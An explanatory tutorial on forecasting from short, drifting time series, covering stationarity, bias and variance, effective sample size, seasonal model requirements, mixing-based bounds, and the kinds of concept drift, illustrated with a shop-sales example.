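# Forecasting with few samples and drifting data

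## Forecasts, time series and stationarity

Time-series forecasting predicts a quantity's future values, such as a shop's sales or a country's inflation rate, from a record of its past ones. The forecaster fits a rule to the record and extends it. This works if the record is long enough to reveal the rule and the rule still holds. Often, however, the record is short and the process that generates it has changed over time. Statisticians call such change *distribution drift*. Each problem has standard remedies on its own, but the two are harder to handle together, because a short record needs more data and the only additional data are older, so they may predate the change.

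Suppose a shop has 40 monthly sales figures for one product. Sales scattered around 100 units for the first 28 months, then around 120 for the last 12, after a competitor closed. The manager wants to forecast sales for month 41. There is only one history to learn from, nobody can rerun it to see how else sales might have gone, and the first 28 months come from a market that no longer exists. The manager also can't see the two levels directly, and has to work out from 40 noisy numbers whether the level moved, when, and by how much.

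To keep the arithmetic simple, let the noise around each level be independent from month to month, with a standard deviation of 10 units (a variance of 100). Real sales are usually positively correlated from month to month, which lowers the *effective sample size*, the number of independent observations that would give the same information.

### Making and scoring a forecast

A *time series* is a sequence of values in time order, usually at equal intervals. Shalizi's textbook chapter *Time Series* (2016) treats the recorded series as one realization of a partly random process, and the task as guessing at the process from that realization. Write the values as $y_1, \dots, y_T$, with $T = 40$ for the shop. The *forecast origin* is the date on which a forecast is made, using only what is known by then. The *horizon* $h$ is the number of steps ahead being forecast, so from an origin at month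 40, month 52 is at horizon 12. The *estimation window* is the set of past observations used to fit the model. It differs from the *look-back window*, which Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, define as the most recent observations that a model takes as input. For example, a model fitted to all 40 months of sales may take only the last three as input.

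Hyndman's *Forecasting in R* defines the forecast error as the observation minus the forecast, $e_t = y_t - \hat{y}_t$. The mean absolute error averages $|e_t|$ and the mean squared error averages $e_t^2$. One miss of 20 units counts as much as two misses of 10 in absolute error, and as much as four in squared error. The mean of the possible outcomes minimises expected squared error, and the median minimises expected absolute error. I mostly use squared error here because it can be split into parts.

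A forecast's error is hard to interpret without a baseline, which is usually one of two simple forecasts. The *persistence* forecast (also called the naive or no-change forecast) equals the last observation, $\hat{y}_{T+h} = y_T$. The *seasonal-naive* forecast equals the last observation from the same season, which for monthly data and horizons up to a year means $\hat{y}_{T+h} = y_{T+h-12}$. The relative measures in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* all use the naive method as the baseline. *Low-hanging fruit*, a textbook chapter on simple methods, cites a 2014 finding by Morlidge that half of the forecasts across several businesses were no more accurate than the no-change forecast.

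The shop's series helps explain why. Two neighbouring months at the same level differ only by the noise in each, so persistence has an expected squared error of $100 + 100 = 200$. In month 29, when the level jumped by 20, the expected squared error rose to $20^2 + 200 = 600$, and in month 30 it returned to 200. The product has no real seasonality, so the seasonal-naive forecast was just as good as persistence before the jump. But it then kept using values from the old level for a full year, so its expected squared error was 600 in each of the months 29 to 40.

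Each simple forecast corresponds to a model of the process. OTexts' *ARIMA models*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, derives persistence from the *random walk*, $y_t = y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$, where $\varepsilon_t$ is unpredictable noise. Every shock in a random walk permanently changes the level, so the latest value is the best forecast. If the level is instead fixed with noise around it, no shock lasts, and the best forecast is the average of all past values. The shop's sales fall between these two models, since most monthly shocks disappeared immediately but one lasted.

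### Stationarity

An average of past values is a sensible forecast only if the future resembles the past in some respect, which stationarity defines precisely. OTexts calls a series stationary if its "statistical properties do not depend on the time" of observation. A series with a trend or a seasonal pattern is not stationary, because its properties depend on the date. A stationary series can still vary widely. Annual counts of lynx furs traded in Canada rise and fall in large cycles, but the textbook classes the series as stationary because the cycles have no fixed length and nobody can predict when they will peak. Google's share price in 2015 was not stationary, but its daily changes were.

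The exact definitions come in two strengths. A process is *strictly stationary* if, for every block length $k$ and every date $t$, the block $(y_1, \dots, y_k)$ has the same joint distribution as the block $(y_t, \dots, y_{t+k-1})$. It is *weakly stationary* if two conditions hold:

$$\mathbb{E}(y_t) = \mu \ \text{ for all } t, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(y_t, y_{t-j}) = \gamma_j \ \text{ for all } t \text{ and } j.$$

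In a weakly stationary series, the mean is constant and the covariance between two values depends only on the gap $j$ between them (with $j = 0$, this means the variance is constant too). Strict stationarity implies weak stationarity whenever the means and variances exist. The reverse fails in general, because the shape of the distribution can change while its mean and covariances stay the same. For example, if the noise changed from symmetric to lopsided but kept the same mean and variance, the series would still be weakly stationary but no longer strictly stationary. This change would not make a linear forecast less accurate in squared error, but it would make an estimate of how often sales will fall below some threshold less accurate.

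The lecture notes *Stationarity* show why the assumption is useful. In the model $y_t = \mu_t + \varepsilon_t$, each date has its own mean. If we could observe many parallel histories, we could estimate $\mu_{17}$ by averaging the seventeenth value across them. But no one can replay a stock price or a cardiogram, so we have only one observation of each date. For the shop, that leaves 40 unknown means and 40 numbers. Weak stationarity replaces the 40 means with one, $\mu$, which all 40 months help to estimate. The shop's mean was 100 up to month 28 and 120 afterwards, so the assumption is false for the full series but true within each stretch.

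Stationarity alone does not make a single history informative. Shalizi gives an extreme example in which the first value is random and every later value equals it. This process is strictly stationary, but a thousand observations of it give no more information than the first. For one history to be informative, the process must also be *ergodic*, which means roughly that the average over one long history approaches the average over all possible histories. A weakly stationary process is ergodic for the mean if the absolute values of its covariances $\gamma_j$ have a finite sum.

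Stationarity is a property of the process, but the forecaster has only the record. Suppose competitors near the shop open and close at random, with odds that never change, and sales run at 100 or 120 accordingly. This process can be stationary. Chen and Wang note that models that switch between hidden states may be stationary or not, depending on their parameters. Forty months with a single jump could come from such switching or from a permanent change, and how useful the old data are depends on which it was. If the change was permanent, the first 28 months are obsolete. If the level switches back and forth, those months show where sales may return, which matters little for month 41 and a good deal for month 52. Formal tests exist, but OTexts warns that they rest on different assumptions and may conflict. The test OTexts uses has stationarity as its null hypothesis, so on a short record a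 failure to reject may only mean that there were too few data.

### Bias, variance and noise

Even with a process that never changes, a forecast from a finite record goes wrong in more than one way. Tibshirani and Wasserman (2015), in *Modeling Basics*, separate the ways as follows. Let the outcome be $Y = f(x) + \varepsilon$, where $f(x)$ is the true average outcome for input $x$ and the noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Let $\hat{f}$ be the rule that the forecaster fitted to past data. Substituting for $Y$ gives

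$$\mathbb{E}\big((Y - \hat{f}(x))^2\big) = \sigma^2 + \mathbb{E}\big((f(x) - \hat{f}(x))^2\big),$$

because the new noise averages to zero and is unrelated to the data behind $\hat{f}$, so the cross term drops out. Adding and subtracting the average fit $\mathbb{E}\hat{f}(x)$ inside the last bracket splits it again:

$$\text{mean squared error} = \underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{irreducible noise}} + \underbrace{\big(f(x) - \mathbb{E}\hat{f}(x)\big)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big((\hat{f}(x) - \mathbb{E}\hat{f}(x))^2\big)}_{\text{variance}}.$$

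*Bias* is the distance between the truth and the average fit across possible samples. *Variance* is how much the fit would change from one sample to another drawn from the same process. EPFL's course page *Error decomposition* illustrates the two with a straight line fitted to curved data, which has high bias however many points one collects, and a tenth-degree polynomial fitted to 20 points, which has high variance that more points would reduce. The page also warns that people often confuse the two things the formula averages over, the noise in the new outcome and the choice of training set. For a time series, averaging over training sets means averaging over histories that could have happened but didn't. The manager can see the total error of past forecasts but not how much of it was bias.

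In an invented example, the manager forecasts month 41 with the average of the last $s$ months. The true level for month 41 is 120 and the irreducible noise is 100. Brock and Nagler (2026), in *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization*, write such an estimation window as a set of weights, with $1/s$ on each of the latest $s$ observations and zero on the rest.

| Window $s$ | Average forecast | Bias² | Variance | Mean squared error | The same, had the level never moved |
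|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (persistence) | 120 | 0 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| 6 | 120 | 0 | 16.7 | 116.7 | 116.7 |
| 12 | 120 | 0 | 8.3 | 108.3 | 108.3 |
| 24 | 110 | 100 | 4.2 | 204.2 | 104.2 |
| 40 (everything) | 106 | 196 | 2.5 | 298.5 | 102.5 |

The average of all 40 months has the smallest variance in the table but the largest error, larger even than that of the crude persistence forecast. The twelve-month window has the smallest error, but to choose it, the manager would have to know when the level moved.

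The bias in the lower rows comes from the age of the data. The model is the right kind, since a constant level correctly describes each stretch. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (Capponi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits prediction error into separate parts due to model misspecification, statistical uncertainty and non-stationarity. Brock and Nagler distinguish a *learning error*, which depends on the amount of data and the flexibility of the model, from a *drift error*, which depends only on how the process changed and how the forecaster weighted the past. For the 40-month average, the learning error is 2.5 and the drift error is 196.

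### Independent draws from one distribution

The standard reason in machine learning for trusting a model on new cases after it has done well on old ones is an assumption that the old cases are independent draws from one fixed distribution and that the new cases come from the same distribution. Since the distribution is the same, the model's average loss on the old cases estimates its expected loss on the next case. Independence makes the variance of that average shrink in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ cases.

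The shop's record fails the first half. Over all 40 months, a constant forecast of 106 has an expected mean squared error of 184, and a constant forecast of 120 has one of 380. For month 41 the order reverses, with 296 for the forecast of 106 and 100 for the forecast of 120. The record therefore gives a precise but wrong ranking of the two forecasts for that month. The second half holds only because the example assumes independent noise. In an actual sales record, a good month tends to follow a good month, so errors cancel more slowly and a run of high values can be mistaken for a new level.

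Theorists first relaxed the assumptions of independence and a fixed distribution one at a time. *Statistical Learning under Nonstationary Mixing Processes* (2015) describes one line of work that allows dependent draws from a fixed distribution and another that allows independent draws from a drifting one. The first line mostly assumes *mixing*, meaning that events far apart in time become nearly independent. *Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Time Series* (2018) proves guarantees for processes that are neither stationary nor mixing. These guarantees rely on a measure of how much the process has drifted, and estimating that measure from data requires a further assumption.

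Some such assumption is unavoidable, because if next month's distribution may be wholly unrelated to the past, learning is "hopeless without further assumptions", as Brock and Nagler put it. The usual assumption is that change is slow or rare. *Locally Linear Continual Learning for Time Series based on VC-Theoretical Generalization Bounds* (2026) assumes that observations arrive much faster than regimes (stretches with one set of parameters) change, so that the distribution is roughly constant within each batch of training data. This is reasonable for weather stations that report often while conditions shift over far longer spans, but much less so for the shop, which has collected twelve figures since its market changed.

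### Why the two problems interact

Capponi and colleagues start from the observation that extra data reduce variance without adding bias when a series is stationary, but may add bias when it drifts, because they come from further back in time. Measuring more often seldom solves this problem. Daily figures for the shop's last twelve months, for example, would add up to the same monthly totals and so give no more information about the average level.

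Capponi and colleagues forecast the returns of 17 US industry portfolios from 1990 to 2016 and scored the forecasts by out-of-sample $R^2$, where zero means no better than always forecasting a return of zero. In the 1990 recession, models fitted to medium and long windows scored below zero, while the shortest fixed window scored 0.009. But long windows did well in the 2001 recession, when the best long-window model scored 0.117, close to the 0.125 of a procedure that chose its window and model afresh as conditions changed. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2026) reaches a similar result in theory for smoothly drifting processes. Weighting the whole past almost equally minimises estimation error but can carry a large bias from old observations, and neither near-equal weights nor weights concentrated on the most recent data are best by default.

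## How much information a short series holds

The shop example assumed independent noise. In most real series the noise is positively correlated, so forty observations may carry only as much information as ten independent ones, or even two.

### Effective sample size

The simplest model of such a series is the *first-order autoregressive* process, or AR(1):

$$y_t - \mu = \rho\,(y_{t-1} - \mu) + \varepsilon_t .$$

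Each deviation from the mean $\mu$ is a fraction $\rho$ of the previous deviation plus a new shock $\varepsilon_t$. If $\rho$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, the process can be stationary, and values $k$ steps apart have correlation $\rho^k$.

The variance of a sum is the sum of all the pairwise covariances. A series of length $n$ has $n$ variances $\gamma_0$ on the diagonal and, for each gap $k$, $n-k$ pairs that each count twice. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the average, which *T-statistic for Autoregressive process* (2018) derives step by step:

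$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar y) = \frac{\gamma_0}{n}\Big[1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\Big(1-\frac{k}{n}\Big)\rho^k\Big].$$

Independent data would give $\gamma_0/n$, so the bracket measures what the correlation costs, and $n$ divided by the bracket is the effective sample size. The same formula works for any pattern of autocorrelation if the actual correlation at lag $k$ replaces $\rho^k$, which is how *A Framework for Initial Transient Detection and Statistical Assessment of Convergence* (2025) applies it to fluid simulations. In a long series the weights $1-k/n$ are close to 1 wherever $\rho^k$ is not negligible. The sum then approaches $\rho/(1-\rho)$ and the bracket approaches $(1+\rho)/(1-\rho)$, so

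$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}.$$

With 100 observations and $\rho = 0.9$, this is $100 \times 0.1/1.9$, or about 5, while the exact formula gives 5.8. If the shop's noise had a correlation of 0.5 between consecutive months, the last twelve months would be equivalent to 4.5 independent months, and the variance of their average would be 22 instead of 8.3.

The formula also shows why measuring more often seldom helps. Sampling the same process twice as often gives 200 readings instead of 100, but the correlation between neighbouring readings rises from 0.9 to $\sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.949$, so the effective sample size rises only from 5.26 to 5.27.

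The count also depends on what the forecaster wants to estimate. *Pitfalls of Climate Network Construction* (2022) calculates it for the correlation between two unrelated AR(1) series. If both have $\rho = 0.9$, the variance of the estimated correlation is 9.53 times as large as for independent data, so 100 pairs of values hold about as much information as ten independent pairs. At $\rho = 0.95$ the factor is 19.51. As $\rho$ approaches 1, the whole series becomes "essentially a single observation".

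### Why short series look less persistent than they are

The formula needs $\rho$, and a short series gives a poor estimate of it. The error is partly systematic. A well-known approximation, usually credited to the statistician Maurice Kendall, puts the bias of the estimate at

$$\mathbb{E}(\hat\rho) - \rho \approx -\frac{1+3\rho}{n}.$$

With 25 observations and $\rho = 0.9$, the bias is $-3.7/25 = -0.148$, so the estimate averages about 0.75. An AR(1) forecast $h$ steps ahead keeps a fraction $\rho^h$ of the current deviation from the mean. Five steps ahead, the correct fraction is $0.9^5$, or 59%, but the average estimate gives 24%. If monthly sales are now 20 units above their mean, the forecast for five months ahead should be 11.8 units above it, but the average estimate gives about 4.8.

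About half of this bias comes from having to estimate the mean. The sample average lies closer to the observed values than the true mean does, so the series seems to cross its mean more often than it does. *The Asymptotic Efficiency of Improved Prediction Intervals* (2009) shows that the bias would be only $-2\rho/n$, or $-0.072$ here, if the forecaster knew the mean. The rest arises because each shock affects later values, which are also inputs to the regression, so the inputs are not independent of the noise.

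The bias also makes the series seem to hold more information than it does. For 25 observations with a true $\rho$ of 0.9, the exact formula gives an effective sample size of 2.0, but using the estimate of 0.75 gives 4.1.

One remedy is to add the bias back to the estimate. Sørbye, Nicolau and Rue (2020), in *Model-based bias correction for short AR(1) and AR(2) processes*, treat the bias as severe below 50 observations and find the linear formula too crude for very short series. They simulated 10,000 series at each of 191 values of $\rho$ between $-0.95$ and $0.95$ and fitted a curve that maps the estimate to the true value. For series of length 15, the correction cut the average bias from $-0.080$ to $-0.0015$ but raised the variance from 0.055 to 0.084, and the root mean squared error rose slightly, from 0.263 to 0.286. At length 30, the root mean squared errors with and without correction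 were nearly equal (0.171 and 0.174). These averages include negative values of $\rho$, where the bias is small or has the opposite sign, so they understate the possible benefit of correction for a strongly persistent series.

Drift can push the estimate the other way. The shop's noise is independent, but the jump from 100 to 120 gives the full 40-month record an apparent lag-one correlation of about 0.4, because months on the same side of the jump resemble each other. An AR(1) model fitted to that record will predict that sales fall back toward the overall average of 106, although they have no real tendency to do so.

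### Parameters against observations

An AR(1) model has two coefficients to estimate, while a seasonal model has many more. For monthly data, the seasonal pattern alone usually takes up 11 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of months. *Minimum Sample Size requirements for Seasonal Forecasting Models* (Hyndman and Kostenko, 2007) gives the bare minimum number of observations for three common types of seasonal model. For exponential smoothing, which updates a level, a trend and a seasonal pattern as each value arrives, the minimum is 17 monthly or 9 quarterly observations, as quoted in the textbook chapter *Know your time series*.

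Counting parameters reproduces both numbers. The monthly model has 16 parameters: a starting level, a starting trend, 11 free seasonal values and three smoothing weights. It needs at least one more observation than it has parameters, so the minimum is 17. The quarterly model has 3 free seasonal values instead of 11, so it has 8 parameters and needs 9 observations. With fewer observations, the margins of error on the seasonal values would be infinite, according to the summary in Foresight (2007), which published the article. The shop has only 12 months of data from its present market, so it cannot fit either model to them.

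Hyndman and Kostenko warn that having the minimum number of observations guarantees very little, because how many more a model needs depends on the noise. Suppose the shop had 36 months of sales at a constant level, with the same noise variance of 100. The average of all 36 months has a variance of 2.8, while an average for each calendar month uses only three values and has a variance of 33.3. Separate monthly averages therefore forecast better only if the true seasonal effects have a variance above about 30, which is a typical swing of 5.5 units. If the seasonal pattern is real but smaller than that, leaving it out of the model gives better forecasts.

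Rules of thumb do not account for this dependence on noise. *Fitting models to short time series*, a post on Hyndman's blog Hyndsight, finds no justification for the minimum of 30 observations that textbooks often give for ARIMA models, the family that includes AR(1). The post recommends checking that a model can be estimated, then choosing among models by the Akaike information criterion, which weighs fit against the number of parameters. Hyndman ran an automatic ARIMA procedure on the 144 series with fewer than 20 observations in the M-competition, an early forecasting contest. The procedure chose a model with at most one parameter for 127 of them and never used more than three.

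Hyndman suggests describing seasonality with a few sine and cosine waves when the seasonal period is long relative to the sample. Each sine-cosine pair uses two parameters, so a smooth yearly cycle might need two or four instead of 11. The rule that observations must outnumber parameters applies only to unregularised fitting. Penalised methods can fit more parameters than there are observations, and some very large models also forecast well.

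### Overlapping windows

Machine-learning models usually take a stretch of recent values as input and learn from many examples. The forecaster creates these examples by sliding a window along the series one step at a time. With three months of input and one month of output, the shop's 40 months become 37 training rows. These rows contain 148 numbers, but they are the same 40 sales figures, most of them appearing four times.

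The copying does limited harm to one-step forecasts because each row still has its own outcome. Outcomes that span several months also overlap. To forecast total sales over twelve months, the manager has 29 overlapping totals, but only three that share no months. Standard errors that treat the 29 totals as independent will be far too small, and one unusual month will affect up to twelve rows.

Gahtan and Bronstein (2025), in *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks*, study neural networks that read windows of 32 past values. When neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.8, only about 230 of roughly 18,000 windows are far enough apart for their proof to treat them as nearly independent. For the same series, the AR(1) formula would give an effective sample size of 2,000. The figures differ because the formula concerns the variance of an average, while the proof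 needs whole windows to be nearly independent.

### Mixing and blocking

Gahtan and Bronstein's count rests on a standard technique in learning theory for series whose dependence fades with time. A *mixing coefficient* measures how fast it fades. McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish use one called $\beta$-mixing in *Generalization error bounds for stationary autoregressive models* (2011):

$$\beta(m) = \big\lVert \mathbb{P}_{\text{past}} \otimes \mathbb{P}_{\text{future}} - \mathbb{P}_{\text{past, future}} \big\rVert_{TV}.$$

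Here the "future" starts $m$ steps after the "past" ends. The first term is the joint distribution the past and future would have if they were independent, and the second is their actual joint distribution. The total variation norm is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event. If $\beta(m)$ falls to zero as $m$ grows, the process is $\beta$-mixing.

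*Blocking* turns this into a sample size. The proof splits the $n$ observations into $2\mu$ blocks of length $m$ and keeps every second one, leaving gaps of $m$ steps between them. It then treats the $\mu$ remaining blocks as independent and adds a small penalty, proportional to $\mu\,\beta(m)$, for the remaining dependence. Longer gaps reduce the penalty but leave fewer blocks.

The resulting bound holds with probability at least $1-\eta$:

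$$\text{expected loss} \;\le\; \text{training loss} + \text{complexity term} + 3M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\eta')}{2\mu}},$$

where $M$ is the largest possible loss and $\eta'$ is $\eta$ minus the dependence penalty. The complexity term measures how well the class of models could fit pure noise. The sample size $n$ has disappeared from the last term, and $\mu$ has taken its place.

For a short series, the bound is too loose to give a useful limit on the error. With 40 observations, blocks of four and 95% confidence, $\mu = 5$ and the last term alone is about $2M$, twice the largest possible loss. Reducing that term to a tenth of $M$ takes almost 2,000 blocks, or about 16,000 observations. Such bounds cover the worst process that meets their assumptions, so actual errors are usually much smaller. In Gahtan and Bronstein's experiments, the gap between training and test loss shrank roughly in proportion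 to $1/n_{\text{eff}}$, much faster than the worst-case rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$.

In the same experiments, more strongly dependent series had smaller gaps than less dependent ones at the same effective sample size, but larger gaps at the same raw length. The smaller gaps don't necessarily show that dependence helps learning, because a series with a correlation of 0.8 needs nine times as many raw values as an independent one to reach the same effective sample size. The formula may undercount what a network can learn from the longer series.

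### When dependence costs little

For one important class of problems, dependence between observations barely reduces accuracy once the series is long enough. Ziemann and Tu (2022), in *Learning with little mixing*, study least squares in the model $Y_t = f_\star(X_t) + W_t$, where the input $X_t$ can be the previous value of the series. They prove that after a minimum length of record, the *burn-in*, the error of the fitted rule shrinks at the same rate as if all the observations were independent. Dependence determines how long the burn-in lasts but does not affect the leading term of the error afterwards.

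The result needs four conditions. The true rule $f_\star$ must be in the class of functions that the forecaster fits. The noise $W_t$ must have mean zero given everything that came before it. The dependence between inputs must fade, though it can fade slowly. The last condition, *hypercontractivity*, requires the average of $g^4$ along the series to be at most a constant times the average of $g^2$ raised to a power greater than one, where $g$ is the difference between any candidate rule and the true one. This excludes rules that match the true one almost everywhere but differ sharply in rare circumstances, which might not occur even in a long record.

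Blocking arguments typically show that the training loss is neither much higher nor much lower than the expected loss for any candidate rule. Ziemann and Tu avoid the usual reduction in effective sample size because they need only a one-sided bound, which shows that a rule far from the truth does not look close to it on the observed inputs. The noise averages out quickly because the past doesn't predict it.

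The AR(1) process shows how this is consistent with an effective sample size of 5. Least squares estimates $\rho$ with a variance of about $(1-\rho^2)/n$, so strong persistence makes the slope easier to estimate, because the inputs vary more relative to the shocks. With 100 observations, estimating the two coefficients adds about 2% to the one-step error variance, whatever the value of $\rho$. But the plain average of the series breaks the second condition, because it treats each deviation from the mean as noise when past deviations predict the next one. Forecasts far ahead converge on the estimated mean and include its error, so 100 observations can be enough to forecast next month but too few to forecast next year.

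How much the result helps a short series depends on the burn-in. In one of Ziemann and Tu's worked cases, for classes of smooth functions, the sufficient length exceeds 264 observations even with independent inputs, if the constant for the size of the class is 1. Real thresholds may be lower, since proofs of this kind tend to use larger constants than necessary, but the theorem does not cover the shop's 40 months. The first condition is also hard to meet. Ziemann and Tu cite an earlier lower bound by Nagaraj and colleagues, which shows that when the fitted class does not contain the truth, the full discount is unavoidable in the worst case. A rule that changes over time breaks the same condition, unless the fitted class also describes the change.

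### Counting regimes instead of observations

Rare circumstances matter most when they are whole regimes. The shop's record contains two regimes and only one change between them. Another year at the new level would make the estimate of 120 more precise but add little information about how often the level jumps. If a jump is equally likely every month, one jump in 39 opportunities is consistent, at 95% confidence, with rates from less than one jump per century to one every seven or eight months.

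*Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (Poudel, 2026) builds this scarcity into a learning bound. Poudel models the data as switching at random between a calm and a crisis regime, with probability $p_{01}$ of entering a crisis and $p_{10}$ of leaving one. For blocks of data to be nearly independent, their length must be inversely proportional to $p_{01}+p_{10}$, so the effective sample size shrinks as regimes last longer. If calm spells last 500 trading days on average and crises 50, eight years of daily data (about 2,000 observations) contain three or four crises, and Poudel's formula gives four independent blocks.

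A second result separates two reasons why the next day's expected loss can differ from the loss on the training mixture. Write $\pi$ for the share of crisis days in the training data, and $R_0$ and $R_1$ for the model's expected loss in calm and crisis. Starting from a calm day,

$$R_{\text{future}} - R_{\text{mix}} = (p_{01} - \pi)(R_1 - R_0).$$

The first factor depends on how the training data were composed and the second on how much worse the model does in a crisis. To show what happens when the training data contain no crisis, Poudel constructs two worlds with identical calm periods and different crises. No learner can tell them apart from calm data alone, so any learner must do badly in at least one, by an amount proportional to $p_{01}$ that does not shrink as the sample grows. Once the training data include crises, the worst-case excess falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}$.

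Poudel tested the idea on daily prices of ten stock indices from 2000 to 2025, training five kinds of model on eight years at a time to predict the next day's direction and testing them on the following two years. A penalty computed from the crisis share that occurred in the test years had a rank correlation of 0.729 with the size of the loss gap. Some of that correlation is built in, because the penalty and the gap both contain the difference between the training and test crisis shares. A penalty that used only information available before the test period had a correlation of 0.084 with the gap, with a confidence interval that included zero. A classifier could separate calm days from crisis days almost perfectly, but eight years of prices contained too few switches between the two to estimate how often future ones would occur.

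## Kinds of change in a series

A forecaster who suspects that a series has changed needs to know what changed. Old data are misleading if the rule linking inputs to outcomes has changed, but they still help to estimate that rule if only the inputs have changed.

### Which part of the distribution changes

Let $x$ be what the forecaster knows at the origin and $y$ the outcome. Their joint distribution has two factors:

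$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x).$$

An *input shift* changes $P(x)$ but not $P(y \mid x)$, while *concept drift* changes $P(y \mid x)$. Suppose a kiosk sells on average $20 + 4x$ ice creams on a day when the temperature is $x$ degrees, so it sells 80 at a typical 15 degrees. A hot summer with a typical temperature of 25 degrees is an input shift. It raises average sales to 120, but a correct rule from cooler years still works. If a nearby café closes and the rule becomes $60 + 4x$, the change is concept drift. The kiosk then sells 120 at the usual 15 degrees, and the old rule forecasts an average of 40 too few ice creams per day.

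Average sales rise from 80 to 120 in both cases, so the sales figures alone don't show which change occurred. The two changes can also cancel out. If a cold spell of 5 degrees follows the café's closure, average sales are 80, as before, although the rule has changed.

*Drift Happens* (2026) treats a change in the outcome distribution $P(y)$ as a third kind, *label shift*. Suppose engineers forecast whether a pump will fail next week from how strongly it vibrates. Strong vibration precedes 80% of failures and also occurs in 10% of weeks not followed by a failure. If pumps fail in 1% of weeks, strong vibration means a 7.5% chance of failure. If the pumps age and the failure rate rises to 5%, the same vibration means a 30% chance. The distribution of vibration given the outcome, $P(x \mid y)$, is the same, but $P(y \mid x)$ has changed because, by Bayes' rule, it depends on $P(y)$. Žliobaitė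 (2010), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, uses this dependence to argue that separating "real" drift in $P(y \mid x)$ from "virtual" drift in $P(x \mid y)$ matters little in practice.

The separation is also hard to maintain when the inputs are past values of the same series. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) defines concept shift as a change in the rule while the input distribution stays stable. In the shop's series, the level jumped in month 29, so the three-month look-back window for the month 32 forecast held only values from the new level. The change in the rule had shifted the inputs within three steps.

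The label also depends on which inputs the model takes. If it takes only past sales, the shop's jump is concept drift. If it also takes whether the competitor is open, the jump is an input shift, and the rule "100 when open, 120 when closed" held throughout. *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series* (2018) writes the general case as one fixed rule $P(y \mid x, C_t)$, where the variable $C_t$ records which concept holds. But the record before month 29 contained no month with the competitor closed, so nobody could have learned the "120 when closed" part of the rule from it.

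Authors use these names in conflicting ways. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Time Series* (Wu, Teng and colleagues, 2025) calls an input shift "covariate shift", the usual term in machine learning. *Causal Explanation of Concept Drift* (2025) uses "concept drift" for any change in the data distribution. *Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift* (2025) uses the term only for a change in the relationship between external variables and the target, and calls changes in a single series' mean, variance or autocorrelation "temporal shift". By that definition, the shop's jump is not concept drift. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) lists seven names for a change in $P(y \mid x)$. One of them, "concept shift", is also in its list of names for any sudden change.

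### How the change unfolds

Žliobaitė's survey classifies drift by its pattern over time, illustrated here with the shop. In *sudden* drift, the competitor closes and the level goes from 100 to 120 in one month. Economists call this a structural break. In *gradual* drift, the competitor closes for occasional months, then more often, then for good, so months at 120 replace months at 100. Early on, the manager may mistake a month at 120 for noise. In *incremental* drift, which many authors also call gradual, the level rises by one unit a month for 20 months, and no single step stands out from noise with a standard deviation of 10. In *recurring* drift, the competitor closes and reopens at unpredictable dates, so an old level returns.

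Sources disagree on whether seasonal changes count as recurring drift. *CaDrift* (2026) counts them. Žliobaitė excludes seasonal patterns with known dates but includes a summer peak in ice cream sales that starts at a different time each year. Žliobaitė's definition is more useful for forecasting. If the calendar predicts a change, the forecaster can make the month an input, and the rule relating inputs to outcomes then stays fixed.

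The pattern also depends on how often the forecaster measures. A transition that takes three weeks looks gradual in daily data but sudden in monthly data. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) notes that the usual definitions of abrupt drift assume a stable period on each side of the change. Without such periods, a run of small abrupt changes looks the same as continuous drift.

### Drift and non-stationarity

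If concept drift means a change in the rule, it is not equivalent to non-stationarity in a time series, although *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) treats them as equivalent. Two simple processes show the difference.

A random walk is not stationary, because its variance grows with every step, but the rule that generates it never changes. Each value is centred on the previous one with the same spread. Only the inputs change, as they cover an ever wider range. The persistence forecast, which predicts that the next value will equal the last, is therefore always the best one, and retraining cannot improve on it.

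The other process fluctuates around one of two means and switches between them with probability 0.01 at each step. If it is equally likely to start at either mean, it is stationary, since it remains equally likely to be at either mean at every later step. A stay at one mean lasts 100 steps on average. A sample of 50 steps has 49 opportunities to switch, so $0.99^{49}$, or about 61%, of such samples contain no switch. A forecaster with one of these samples sees fluctuations around a single mean, and the next switch looks like a structural break.

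*A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data* (2023) attributes this mismatch to the forecaster having only one history, while stationarity concerns all possible histories. *A probability theoretic approach to drifting data in continuous time domains* (2019) shows formally that a stationary process has no drift, but a process whose individual values have the same distribution on every date need not be stationary. For example, neighbouring values may become more correlated halfway through the series.

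### One break can pass for a random walk

Economists often test whether a series is a random walk with a *unit-root test*. In the AR(1) model, a random walk has a coefficient $\rho$ of 1, and the test checks whether the estimate is far enough below 1 to rule this out. The alternative is a series that keeps returning to a trend line. *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis* (Perron, 1989) showed that if the trend line has a single break, standard tests cannot reject the random walk, even with unlimited data.

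Stock explains why in *Unit Roots, Structural Breaks and Trends*. If the slope of the trend changes once, the test fits one straight line to a bent trend, and the deviations from the line form a V. Neighbouring deviations are nearly equal and stay far from zero for long stretches, which pushes the estimated coefficient towards 1. More data make the V larger relative to the noise. A jump in level does less damage because the test still rejects the random walk given enough data, but it has little power if the jump is large. If the shop's jump had been 60 units instead of 20, the apparent lag-one correlation of its record would be about 0.8 instead of 0.4.

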